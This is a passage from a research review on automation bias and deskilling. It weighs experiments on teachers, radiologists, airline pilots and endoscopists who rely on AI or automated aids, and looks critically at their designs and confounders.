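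Experts with more years in the field relied on the AI less. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it), reliance fell by about 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience. This fits the mammogram trial, in which wrong suggestions harmed the performance of very experienced radiologists less than that of beginners. But relying less on the AI also means accepting fewer of its good corrections, so experience could protect people from bad advice just by making them less willing to change their minds.

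### Teachers correcting a colleague or a machine

None of this shows that people follow wrong advice because a machine gave it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this by changing only the stated source of the advice. They showed 1,339 Greek schoolteachers a student's exercise already marked 5 out of 10, with a list of which of the five answers were correct. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had. Half of the teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, so the given mark was too harsh. The other half saw one with a single correct answer, which deserved a 2, so the given mark was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own mark.

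When the given mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.39 points from the fair mark on average, and those who thought it came from an AI ended up 1.59 points away, which is 14% further. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased this distance by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

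The AI label made teachers more willing to let a harsh mark stand, but most of the error they left uncorrected also remained with a human label. Teachers who were checking a colleague's mark removed only about half of a three-point error, even though the fair mark was easy to work out from the list. An earlier experiment found that the label made little difference to physicians. These results suggest that people have trouble correcting wrong advice from any source, and that attributing it to AI sometimes makes this a little worse.

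Goulas and colleagues attribute the different effects of harsh and lenient marks to how able and responsible the teachers thought the grader was, and suggest that strictness makes an AI seem competent. The evidence for this is weak, since the teachers rated the grader after giving their own mark and may have credited it with ability because they had just agreed with it. They also rated human graders as more able than the AI whether the mark was harsh or lenient, though the gap was smaller when it was harsh.

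In the paper, the label had a significant effect among younger teachers, postgraduate teachers and technologically confident teachers, but not in the opposite groups. Some of the estimates overlap enough that the groups may not differ. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, a summary by one of the researchers' universities, presents these teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark, which is a stronger claim than the paper makes. If the groups do differ, the pattern resembles the rising part of Horowitz and Kahn's curve, where reliance on AI increases with familiarity.

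Experts can also rely on AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that showing them the predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own information. This is a mistake if both come from the same X-ray, because a shadow that misleads the radiologist may also mislead the AI, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

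Medical training may not do much to help doctors notice when an AI has sorted patients into meaningless groups. DHInsights reports experiments by Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues in which doctors misjudged how well a treatment worked after an AI had classified the patients by their sensitivity to it. In one experiment, the patients recovered just as often without the treatment, and the doctors failed to notice. They did no better than laypeople had in an earlier study.

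### Whether low stakes explain the results

Whether experts in an experiment follow wrong advice or give good advice too little weight may depend on what they have to gain from checking it. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) reviewed studies of AI systems that explain their recommendations and counted nine that found automation bias and four that did not. The count is inexact because one study appears twice among the nine, and their breakdown of the studies that found bias adds up to ten.

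Of the studies that found automation bias, five recruited people who do small online jobs for money and gave them tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used people with relevant expertise on tasks unlike their work. Three gave experts familiar tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no automation bias also used experts on familiar tasks. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the reported bias may come from participants who had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly.

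The suggestion is plausible, since someone paid a few cents per case earns more by agreeing with the AI and moving on. But the experts in these studies differed from the online workers in knowledge as well as motivation, and knowledge alone could account for the result. The tasks differed too. In most of the positive studies, people made predictions about the future, which are harder to check than, say, a mark on a scan. Counting positive and negative studies also gives a small study that missed a real effect as much weight as a large one that found it.

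The experiments with professionals only partly fit the suggestion. The pathologists and teachers did something close to their own work, and the effects were modest. But the radiologists in the mammogram trial were also doing their own kind of task, and wrong AI advice badly misled even the very experienced ones. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine were in a realistic simulator, so familiar work evidently doesn't guarantee a small effect. Low stakes could still have contributed, since a mistake wouldn't harm any passenger or patient, and the teachers' reward was a 50-cent donation to charity.

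An experimenter could test the suggestion directly by paying some people for each correct judgement and others a flat fee, and giving half of each group an aid. The unaided groups would be needed because careless people make more mistakes with or without advice. If payment reduced errors by the same amount with and without the aid, it would have made people more careful in general but no less prone to automation bias. None of the experiments described here varied payment in this way. Mosier and colleagues came closest when they tried to make pilots accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect.

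Even if low incentives turn out to explain much of the bias, the results would still matter outside the laboratory. A doctor reading her eightieth normal scan of the day has a strong reason to care about the patient but gets little immediate reward for checking the AI again. She may then behave much like the online worker, though probably not when she has a difficult case.

### Errors that outlast the aid

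In the experiments described so far, people could see the wrong advice when they made the mistake. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, build on their 2023 experiment, in which people kept making an AI's mistake after they stopped using it. Participants classified images of tissue samples in a simulated medical diagnosis. They had a clear rule to follow and could do the task well unaided. Some worked with an AI that was systematically wrong about certain samples, in a way they could have noticed. They followed its advice and made errors they would otherwise have avoided, and they reproduced its bias when they later worked alone.

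In three further experiments, Vicente and Matute tried to prevent this. The disease and the AI were fictitious, so participants had no prior knowledge of them. For some participants, a larger share of dark cells meant the patient was ill, and for others a larger share of light cells did. Depending on the version, the AI either found the disease in healthy patients or missed it in sick ones. Participants classified 60 samples with the AI and then 25 alone.

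In the first experiment, some participants learned that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others that 80% were correct, and a third group learned nothing about its accuracy. The first two statements are equivalent, but the one about errors did more to stop people from following wrong recommendations and adopting the AI's bias. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be wrong or biased also reduced the bias people adopted. The third experiment added a group that received the warning but classified all the samples without help. The warning partly protected people who worked with the AI, but they still made more errors than this unaided group. Whether the AI raised false alarms or missed cases made no significant difference.

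Inherited bias is a learned error, although a lower score after the aid is removed can look like skill decay. These participants had no old skill to lose, and they had just done the task 60 times, in practice that included the AI's mistake. It isn't quite failed skill formation either, because they had learned something false rather than simply missed a chance to learn.

The pattern of errors can help distinguish skill loss from inherited bias. People who have lost skill should make more mistakes of various kinds, including on samples the AI had classified correctly. People who have inherited a bias should repeat the AI's mistake on the kind of sample where the AI made it, but classify other samples as well as before. An experimenter who records only the overall score in a removal test could confuse the two.

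Picking up an aid's habits need not be harmful, and with a good model it would be a way of learning. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues (2024) in which clinicians' decisions changed after they had repeatedly seen an AI model's predictions, apparently because they had unintentionally worked out its criteria. The experiments may exaggerate how easily a specialist would pick up a bias, since it is more reasonable to learn from an AI about an invented disease than to let it overrule twenty years of clinical experience. Participants classified 25 samples without the AI, which can't show whether they would still make the error months later.

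An inherited bias needs a different remedy from a rusty skill. A doctor who is merely out of practice can improve by working without the aid for a while. But if she has learned from the aid to overlook a certain kind of tumour, working alone won't help unless somebody shows her the tumours she missed.

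## Airline pilots' flying skills after years of automation

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) ran a removal test on sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots by switching off the automation and watching them fly. People writing about AI still cite the result.

The pilots, seven captains and nine first officers, were volunteers. They averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, including 623 in the past year, so they were flying regularly. But they had spent about three quarters of their flying time in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route and guides the aircraft from each point to the next. All sixteen remembered thorough training in basic instrument flying early in their careers. Only two still sometimes practised it with all the automation off, and none practised navigating by radio beacon alone.

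### Taking the automation away in steps

Each pilot flew a NASA simulator into Memphis, an airport that was new to most of them. The co-pilot worked for the experimenters and carried out tasks on request, but gave no advice or warnings.

In one condition, the autopilot flew the aircraft. In another, the pilot moved the controls using the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer, so a computer still calculated each correction. In a third, the pilot had no flight director and worked out the corrections from the instruments. Pilots call this flying on raw data. The flight management computer supplied the route in all three.

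Casner and colleagues counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or when the course needle reached the end of its scale. The pilots made errors on 53 of the 672 assignments they flew by hand, or about 8%. In 32 hand-flown approaches, they lost the sideways guidance beam once and the vertical one twice, and each time they noticed quickly and broke off the approach.

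The pilots had more trouble with speed. When they abandoned a landing and climbed away, they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments in one hand-flown condition and 2 of 32 in the other. (The higher figure is for the raw-data condition in the paper's table, but for the flight-director condition in its text.) On the arrival, speed errors were most common when pilots steered by hand with the automatic throttle on. The researchers suspected a problem with the throttle system or with the pilots' understanding of it, neither of which is strictly a matter of manual skill.

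Next, the experimenters took away the flight management computer, so the pilots had to navigate with radio beacons and a paper chart. Almost all of them could still tune a beacon and fly to it. But four never set the final approach course printed on the chart, and they passed two miles or more to one side of the point where they should have decided whether to land. Three others announced that point at least three miles too early or too late. Three pilots descended below the minimum altitude, six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing, and four failed to start a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud. Fifteen of the sixteen pilots made at least one such error.

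The pilots could work the radio equipment, so Casner and colleagues concluded that the difficulty was keeping track of where the aircraft was and what had to happen next. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating this mental picture is "flat-out intellectual work".

The experimenters also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument faults, then made instruments fail. This made omission errors easy, but with one exception all sixteen pilots noticed every failure. They had more trouble after noticing. When one altimeter lagged, eleven pilots compared it with the others in the cockpit, and twelve strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude. Those twelve followed the faulty altimeter and ignored the flight director, so this was not automation bias.

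In the hardest failure, every airspeed reading was wrong. Fifteen of the sixteen pilots followed the readings until the stall warning went off. Half then resolved the problem after at most two warnings, while the others had four to thirteen. At the first warning, fourteen pilots lowered the nose, but only five added thrust.

### What the pilots were thinking about

Automation is supposed to give pilots time to follow the progress of the flight. Pilots who use the time that way check the computer's route against the chart and estimate when to descend, so they keep practising navigation even though a machine does it. Casner and colleagues therefore wanted to know what the pilots paid attention to.

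About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilot whether she was thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally, or something else. With the autopilot on, pilots reported unrelated thoughts 20% of the time. The figure fell to about 12% when they steered by hand with the flight director and to 7% when they flew on raw data.

Pilots who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings during the airspeed failure (0.76). The number of unrelated thoughts they reported did not correlate significantly with hand-flying errors. The researchers took this as support for the idea that navigation skills decline in pilots who stop following the flight while the automation is flying.

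The evidence for that is thin. With sixteen pilots, a correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The experimenters also recorded the pilots' thoughts on one day in a simulator, not over the years in which their skill would have decayed. A pilot who was tired or bored that day might let her mind wander and also forget to look at the chart, without having lost any skill. We might then expect her to hand-fly badly too. The researchers found no sign of that, but the pilots made few hand-flying errors, so a correlation would have been hard to detect.

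### Whether the pilots had lost anything

Nobody had tested these sixteen pilots on the same tasks ten years earlier, and no group of similar pilots who navigated by radio beacon every day flew the same scenarios. This removal test therefore measured only what the pilots could do in the simulator. Describing the result as "retention," as the paper's title does, requires an assumption about what they could do before.

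The assumption that the pilots once had these skills is reasonable for some of the tasks. Airline pilots must once have shown an examiner that they could fly a published approach, and most of the sixteen pilots did not fly this one correctly. The assumption is less reasonable for the instrument failures. Three of the pilots did not report considerable early training in puzzling instrument readings, so they may never have learned the skill. Those who said they practised such failures at their airline did no better than the rest, perhaps because the practice covers only a few familiar faults.

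The contrast between hand-flying and navigation is also less secure than it looks. Pilots made errors on 27 of the 160 navigation tasks, or 17%, about twice the rate for hand-flying. But these rates depend on how strictly the researchers marked each task. If they had allowed 100 feet of altitude error instead of 300, the pilots' hand-flying might have looked as poor as their navigation. The pilots could also have made twice as many navigation errors as hand-flying errors when they first qualified, in which case neither skill has declined more than the other.

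### Short-haul and long-haul pilots

Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann appear to contradict Casner's result in *Flying the Needles: Flight Deck Automation Erodes Fine-Motor Flying Skills Among Airline Pilots* (2016). They tested 126 pilots from one European airline, which picked them at random from its roster. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar reanalysed the same flights and described them in more detail in *Stirring the Pot* (2018). The pilots approached Munich in a simulator, in gusty wind and low cloud, and the autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown. They then had to follow the landing beams as accurately as they could using raw data.

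About half the pilots flew the Airbus A320 on short routes, and the rest flew the larger A340 on long ones. The figures are averages for each group.

| | Pilots | Age | Flight hours | Years since flight school | Landings in past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 30 | 3,438 | 6 | 16.1 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 36 | 7,204 | 12 | 2.4 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 43 | 11,276 | 18 | 16.6 |
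| Long-haul captains | 29 | 50 | 14,969 | 24 | 3.5 |

A pilot's fleet was the best predictor of flying accuracy, and long-haul pilots were less accurate. Recent practice mattered more than total flight hours or time since flight school.

Cockpit displays mark deviations from the beam in dots. Between 1,000 and 270 feet, where the approach is most demanding, short-haul pilots were typically 0.12 to 0.15 dots off to the side and 0.17 to 0.18 dots off vertically, depending on how actively they corrected. Long-haul pilots were about twice as far off, at 0.24 to 0.28 dots to the side and 0.31 to 0.41 vertically. On average, both groups stayed well within the licensing limit of one dot.

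This removes most of the conflict between the two papers. Casner and colleagues recorded a course error only when the needle reached the end of its scale. A long-haul pilot who flew the whole approach a third of a dot too high would worsen her group's average in Haslbeck and Hoermann's study but get a perfect score in Casner's. The 747 pilots could have been as imprecise as the A340 pilots without Casner and colleagues noticing. Casner's study also had no short-haul pilots for comparison, so it couldn't have found the difference that Haslbeck and Hoermann found.

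Researchers still disagree about how good hand-flying has to be to count as intact, and some of the evidence goes against Casner. In an earlier comparison, apparently with many of the same pilots, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, looked at the largest deviation each pilot made. Seven of 27 long-haul captains went outside the licensing limits at some point, compared with two of 30 short-haul first officers. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, had 30 airline pilots fly five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation and found their performance below the standard for an airline transport licence.

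Pilots must once have met the licensing standard, so it can roughly stand in for an earlier test. These results therefore suggest that some pilots had lost skill, although a pilot could also briefly exceed a limit because of a bad night in the simulator. Casner's volunteers may have been better than most, since pilots who doubt their flying have little reason to volunteer for a test. Haslbeck and colleagues gave this as a reason for having the airline choose their participants. Casner and colleagues also described some rustiness in hand-flying and recommended more practice at it.

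### Why comparing working pilots cannot isolate automation

The factors in the table are closely related. Long-haul captains have the most experience, but they are also the oldest, left flight school longest ago and make few landings. The earlier comparison was between these captains and short-haul first officers, who differ from them in all four respects.

Testing captains and first officers from both the short-haul and long-haul fleets helped separate the possible causes. The short-haul captains were older than the long-haul first officers and had left flight school six years earlier, so they should have flown worse if age or time since training were the main cause. But fleet was the best predictor of performance, which is hard to reconcile with either explanation.

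But the table cannot separate the effect of recent landings from the effect of the aircraft, because everyone with many recent landings flew the A320 and everyone with few flew the A340, which is over four times as heavy and comes in to land faster. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, and Haslbeck and colleagues argued that pilots can control both with similar precision. However, the long-haul A340 pilots made more sidestick movements and combined pitch and roll more often, which went with larger deviations, and the researchers could not tell whether this came from lack of practice or from the larger aircraft. Having the pilots swap simulators would not settle the question, because everyone would then be flying an unfamiliar type.

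A more basic problem with the subtitle is that the A320 and A340 fleets don't represent high and low automation. Airbus gave the two aircraft very similar cockpits, and the pilots of both routinely use an autopilot. The fleets differ in how often a pilot gets to land, which depends mostly on route length. A pilot who crossed oceans in an aircraft with no autopilot would also land only a few times a month, though she would get more practice at holding a course. The comparison supports the claim that people who rarely do a manual task do it less precisely, but automation is only one reason a pilot might rarely do it.

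Veillette's 1995 experiment, which Haslbeck and colleagues summarise, addressed the question more directly by comparing pilots used to automated flight decks with pilots used to conventional ones. The pilots used to automation strayed further from the ideal path when they flew by hand. But airlines don't assign pilots to aircraft at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Gan and Gan (2026) reviewed the aviation evidence in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* and concluded that none of it isolates how a change in practice affects how well pilots later fly without automation. An airline could answer much of this question by choosing pilots at random within one fleet, having half of them fly more approaches by hand for a year, and testing everyone before and after.

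### An experiment on flight planning

There is a controlled experiment on one thinking task, although it tested students instead of pilots. For *Cognitive skill degradation*, a project with Michael Dorneich at Iowa State University, Volz first interviewed six experienced pilots about planning a flight. They singled out calculation and estimation as hard for novices. They also explained that estimation still matters when a computer does the calculations, because a pilot who knows roughly how much fuel she needs will notice if she has entered the wrong wind.

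Volz then taught students with no experience of flight planning to work out headings, speeds, distances and fuel on a circular slide rule. Each student trained until they got every question on a practice test right. They then did five trials, two weeks apart. Everyone used the slide rule in the first trial. In the next three, one group kept using it, a second used an automated version, and a third alternated between the two. In the last trial, eight weeks after the first, everyone used the slide rule. Of 59 students, 46 finished.

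| Group | Students | First trial | Last trial | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand throughout | 18 | 70% | 50% | −20 points |
| Alternating | 12 | 83% | 47% | −36 points |
| Automated in between | 16 | 77% | 37% | −40 points |

Compared with the group that worked by hand, automation cost the students

*(37 − 77) − (50 − 70) = −20 points.*

The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). Students in the automated group also found the last trial more of a strain than the first, but those who worked by hand did not.

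Unlike the studies of pilots, this experiment had random assignment, a score from before the automation and a comparison group. But the effect is small in practical terms. Each trial had six questions, so 20 points is a little more than one question. The automated group also started 7 points ahead, and in the last trial it was only 13 points behind, which is less than one question. The alternating group did nearly as badly as the automated one, although it had an extra session by hand halfway through.

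The students who worked by hand throughout lost their 20 points by the second trial and then stayed level. They got no feedback on their answers, so they had little chance to improve. Much of the skill seems to have disappeared in the first two weeks because nobody had learned it very well, which limits how far the result applies to a captain with thousands of flying hours.

Volz also had no group that did no problems at all for the eight weeks. If such a group's scores had also fallen by 40 points, using the automated tool would have been no worse than doing nothing, and the whole loss would have come from missing practice. If they had fallen by 60, the tool would have preserved some of the skill, which is roughly what Casner hoped attentive monitoring might do. The experiment does show that working through the same problems with the tool was a poor substitute for working through them by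 hand.

### Control skills and thinking skills

The best support for the idea that thinking skills fade faster than control skills comes from people who stopped flying altogether, not from people who flew with automation. Casner and colleagues based their predictions on an experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971), who trained pilots to proficiency and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls held up well if they had learned it well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight had deteriorated significantly.

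Physical and mental flying skills overlap. Gan and Gan cite earlier research in which skills faded faster for cognitive and accuracy-based tasks than for physical ones. Holding a needle within a fraction of a dot is both physical and accuracy-based. This may be why pilots can seem fine when a test checks whether they keep the aircraft roughly on course, but rusty when it measures how far the needle moves.

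Some thinking skills also seem to fade more easily than others. Lubold, Finseth and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Skill Degradation*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, compared eight airline pilots who were current with eight who had been away from flying for six to twelve months and eight who had been away for one to two years. Collecting information, combining it and estimating seemed more likely to suffer than predicting, planning and communicating. Knowledge of how the automatic systems work and interact was the most vulnerable of the kinds of knowledge they examined. Managing the automation is therefore also a skill that pilots can lose, and a pilot who spent her year away flying by hand might come back worse at it. These findings are tentative because each group had only eight pilots, and the researchers noted that time away did not fully account for the differences.

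Summaries usually drop these qualifications. Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, reported that extensive use of automated cockpit systems causes pilots to lose some cognitive skills, a causal claim that Casner's experiment can't support. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, call aviation the best-established template for deskilling. Citing Casner's paper, they describe a pattern in which automation degrades thinking skills but leaves motor skills largely intact. Haslbeck and Hoermann's findings, taken alone, could suggest nearly the opposite pattern.

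In December 2025, *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis*, a trade publication from Halldale, reported that 30% of pilots at one large airline made excessive, repeated rudder movements after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. This deserves the airline's attention whatever the cause, but a single measurement can't show that these pilots have lost a skill.

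## Endoscopists working without AI after using it routinely

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers nineteen doctors at four Polish clinics. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unaided examinations before the clinics introduced an AI system, and in 22.4% of unaided examinations afterwards. The studies of airline pilots had no record of how well the same people had performed before they relied on automation.

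In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly withdrawing the tube, mainly to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of her colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancer. But the rate also depends on how many of a doctor's patients have adenomas, and finding four in one colonoscopy counts the same as finding one.

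AI polyp detection software analyses the camera's video and draws a box around anything that looks like a growth. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of twenty randomised trials in which the software raised the detection rate by an average of 8.1 percentage points.

The Polish clinics introduced the system in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial, so from then on it switched itself on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with 648 from the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each clinic after the introduction, while the doctors were getting used to the system. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. The doctors had no AI advice during the procedures compared, unlike the pathologists who followed wrong AI estimates.

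The adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors had been finding adenomas in 28.4% of examinations, so this is a relative fall of about 21%.

### Whether something besides the AI changed

Patients in the second period were slightly younger (median age 59 instead of 62), which should lower detection, but more of them were men (45% instead of 38%), which should raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex, for whether the patient was over 60, for alarm symptoms such as bleeding, and for differences between the doctors' usual rates. They left out sedation, bowel cleansing, clinic and the doctor's experience because none of these significantly predicted detection. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.69, with a confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.89. Applying that ratio to the original 28.4% gives about 21.5%, so the adjustment hardly changed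 the result.

Age can't explain most of the fall, even though dividing patients into those over and under 60 is a crude way to adjust for it. In a later Norwegian study, the odds of finding a sizeable polyp rose by about 17% with every five years of age. At that rate, a three-year age difference would account for only about two of the six points, even with no adjustment for age.

A bigger problem is that patients may have been examined for different reasons in the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, early in the second period, and the clinics gave the freed appointments to patients on the waiting list. If those patients had fewer adenomas than the earlier ones, detection would have fallen even if the doctors worked as well as before. The researchers couldn't adjust for this properly because they didn't know why 37% of the patients had been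 examined.

The results on AI days also raise doubts about the patients. With the system on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 colonoscopies, which is better than on the days without it but still below the 28.4% they had achieved before they had any AI. A randomised trial of the same device had found a relative gain of about 20%. If neither the patients nor the doctors had changed, we would therefore expect about 34% on AI days. A drop in the number of patients with adenomas would explain why both rates were low. So would doctors who examined less carefully whether or not the system was on. (The difference between 25.3% and 28.4% was not statistically significant, so chance may also have played a part.)

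Budzyń and colleagues suggest that these figures may make the aid look more useful than it is, because doctors in the randomised trials could also have become worse at working without AI. This is possible, but it assumes that AI caused the fall in Poland, which is still in question.

The choice of which procedures to do without AI is less of a concern, because the date determined whether AI was used. If doctors had been free to turn the system on for difficult patients, the unaided group might have contained the easy ones.

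Time trends are harder to rule out, because no similar clinic went without AI during the same months. The researchers argued that experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much on their own in so short a time. That is reasonable, but a sudden event such as the suspension of screening could still have affected the comparison. The same reasoning also makes it less likely that AI caused the doctors to lose much skill in three months.

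The fall varied widely between clinics. The paper gives the first-period figures and the totals, and subtracting the first from the second gives the second-period figures.

| Clinic | Before AI | After AI | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
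| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |

Rates fell the most at the two clinics where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. But it should also have raised the rates at the two clinics that started low, and neither improved. Regression to the mean may explain why Clinic 3's rate fell so far, but not the fall across all four clinics.

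The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the fourteen men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. There is no obvious reason why AI would affect women so much more. A few doctors or one clinic may account for much of the result. If so, the 1,443 procedures are weaker evidence than a sample of that size would usually provide.

A heavier workload is another possible explanation. Rosenbluth, in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, says that the doctors did about twice as many colonoscopies after the AI arrived and may have paid less attention to each. The count rose from 795 to 1,382, but it leaves out screening examinations. Diagnostic patients took over the screening appointments, so the doctors may have been no busier than before. The first-period counts are also strangely even, at almost exactly 200 per clinic. The paper does not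 report whether the researchers collected a fixed number from each clinic, but if they did, the counts are poor evidence of workload.

The researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent withdrawing the tube. Those data would have helped, because a hurried doctor inspects less of the bowel.

### Lost skill or less effort

Even if AI did cause the fall, a lower detection rate doesn't show whether doctors had become less able to recognise, for example, a flat adenoma, or had stopped looking carefully. The comment published with the paper, which Healthcare in Europe (2025) quotes, nevertheless called it "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling".

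Skill decay comes from lack of practice, but after these doctors began using AI, they still did nearly half of the colonoscopies in the analysis without it. That gave them plenty of practice, unlike a long-haul pilot who lands three times a month. It would be surprising if doctors with decades of experience lost a fifth of their detection rate in three months while regularly practising unaided.

The researchers mainly suggest that doctors who get used to the aid become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists' eyes travelled less across the screen when AI was on, and another in which physicians reading mammograms detected less when they expected computer support. Both fit the idea that people search less when they expect help. But the Polish doctors knew they had no help on the unaided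 days, so a habit of searching less would have to persist without the aid, which neither experiment shows.

In a letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested a more favourable reading, which they call skill reallocation. A doctor who trusts the system to spot growths may give less attention to each frame of video and more to exposing hidden parts of the bowel. This could be a sensible division of work as long as the AI is running. The Polish study did not measure where the doctors directed their attention, so it does not show that reallocation is already happening, although they wrote that it does.

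The other outcomes do little to support or undermine the main finding, though some critics think they count against any real loss of skill. Margondai and colleagues note that neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced lesions fell significantly. But adenomas per colonoscopy went from 0.54 to 0.43, a fall of about 20%, which is almost the same relative fall as in the main result. It missed statistical significance because the number of adenomas varies so much between patients. Advanced adenomas stayed level at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, but they were so rare that the data could not rule out a fall of a fifth. They are also usually bigger, so a slightly less attentive doctor might still find them.

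Budzyń and two co-authors replied to the letters from van de Sande and colleagues and others. They described their work as hypothesis-generating and asked for trials that pay careful attention to control conditions and time effects. They also wrote that detection fell once AI "was withdrawn", which is misleading because the clinics still used it on other days. They cited Haslbeck and Hoermann's study of pilots as support from another field, but it is also hard to separate automation from other causes in that study.

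The researchers had sounded more confident earlier, when they told The Hospitalist that the result pointed to "a genuine change in behavior", though that is still a weaker claim than a loss of skill. According to Centrum.cz's *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí*, Romańczyk told another interviewer that the team couldn't tell whether the doctors saw less without AI or examined patients differently. The team also did not test whether the fall was reversible.

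### Later results from Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) provides the best later evidence on what happens after AI is withdrawn. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm instead of counting adenomas, because confirming an adenoma requires a laboratory result.

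| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was gone. For the experienced doctors, who better match the Polish ones, the odds ratio was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The interval excludes a lasting effect as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but at its lower end their rate would still have dropped from 28.3% to about 23%. The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that they may have been averse to using it. If they paid it little attention, they had little reason to become dependent on it.

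The less experienced doctors did better with the AI, but their results afterwards are hard to interpret. By the third phase, nearly two years had passed on average since their first colonoscopy in the study, and three of the seven did no more than 25 examinations in that phase. Beginners should improve over two years, and there was no comparison group that learned without AI, so it remains possible that the doctors failed to develop skills they would otherwise have gained. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared trainees taught with and without AI and reported better results for those taught with it, but they studied only six endoscopists and used existing records.

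Pedersen and colleagues, who share a co-author with the Polish team, suggest that the two findings are compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would make reduced effort or a change of habit a more likely explanation, though a rusty skill can also come back quickly with practice. The Norwegian results are also averages over a whole phase, so a short dip at the beginning could easily go unnoticed.

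A Japanese study makes this reconciliation less convincing. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed endoscopists at one hospital that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Like the Polish doctors, these endoscopists alternated between working with and without AI. Their unaided detection did not decline over three years. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved, and the others stayed about the same.

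Alternating with AI evidently doesn't lower unaided performance everywhere, if it does so at all. But the Japanese study had no group that never used AI, and three years of ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the researchers concede that the effects are difficult to separate because the doctors used both methods throughout. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that the team included developers of the AI system, but it goes too far in calling the study the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists. It also states that the decline in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced doctors, although every doctor in that study was highly experienced.

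Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed to another result from Japan. The doctors found more invasive cancers in the patients they examined without AI. They suggest that the AI's boxes distract doctors with trivial growths. The researchers replied that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, too large for AI to make much difference, so the patients probably differed in ways that the matching had missed. Either way, the detection rate is an incomplete measure of a doctor's skill, because finding a single tiny adenoma is enough for an examination to count in full.

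### A trial that could separate skill from effort

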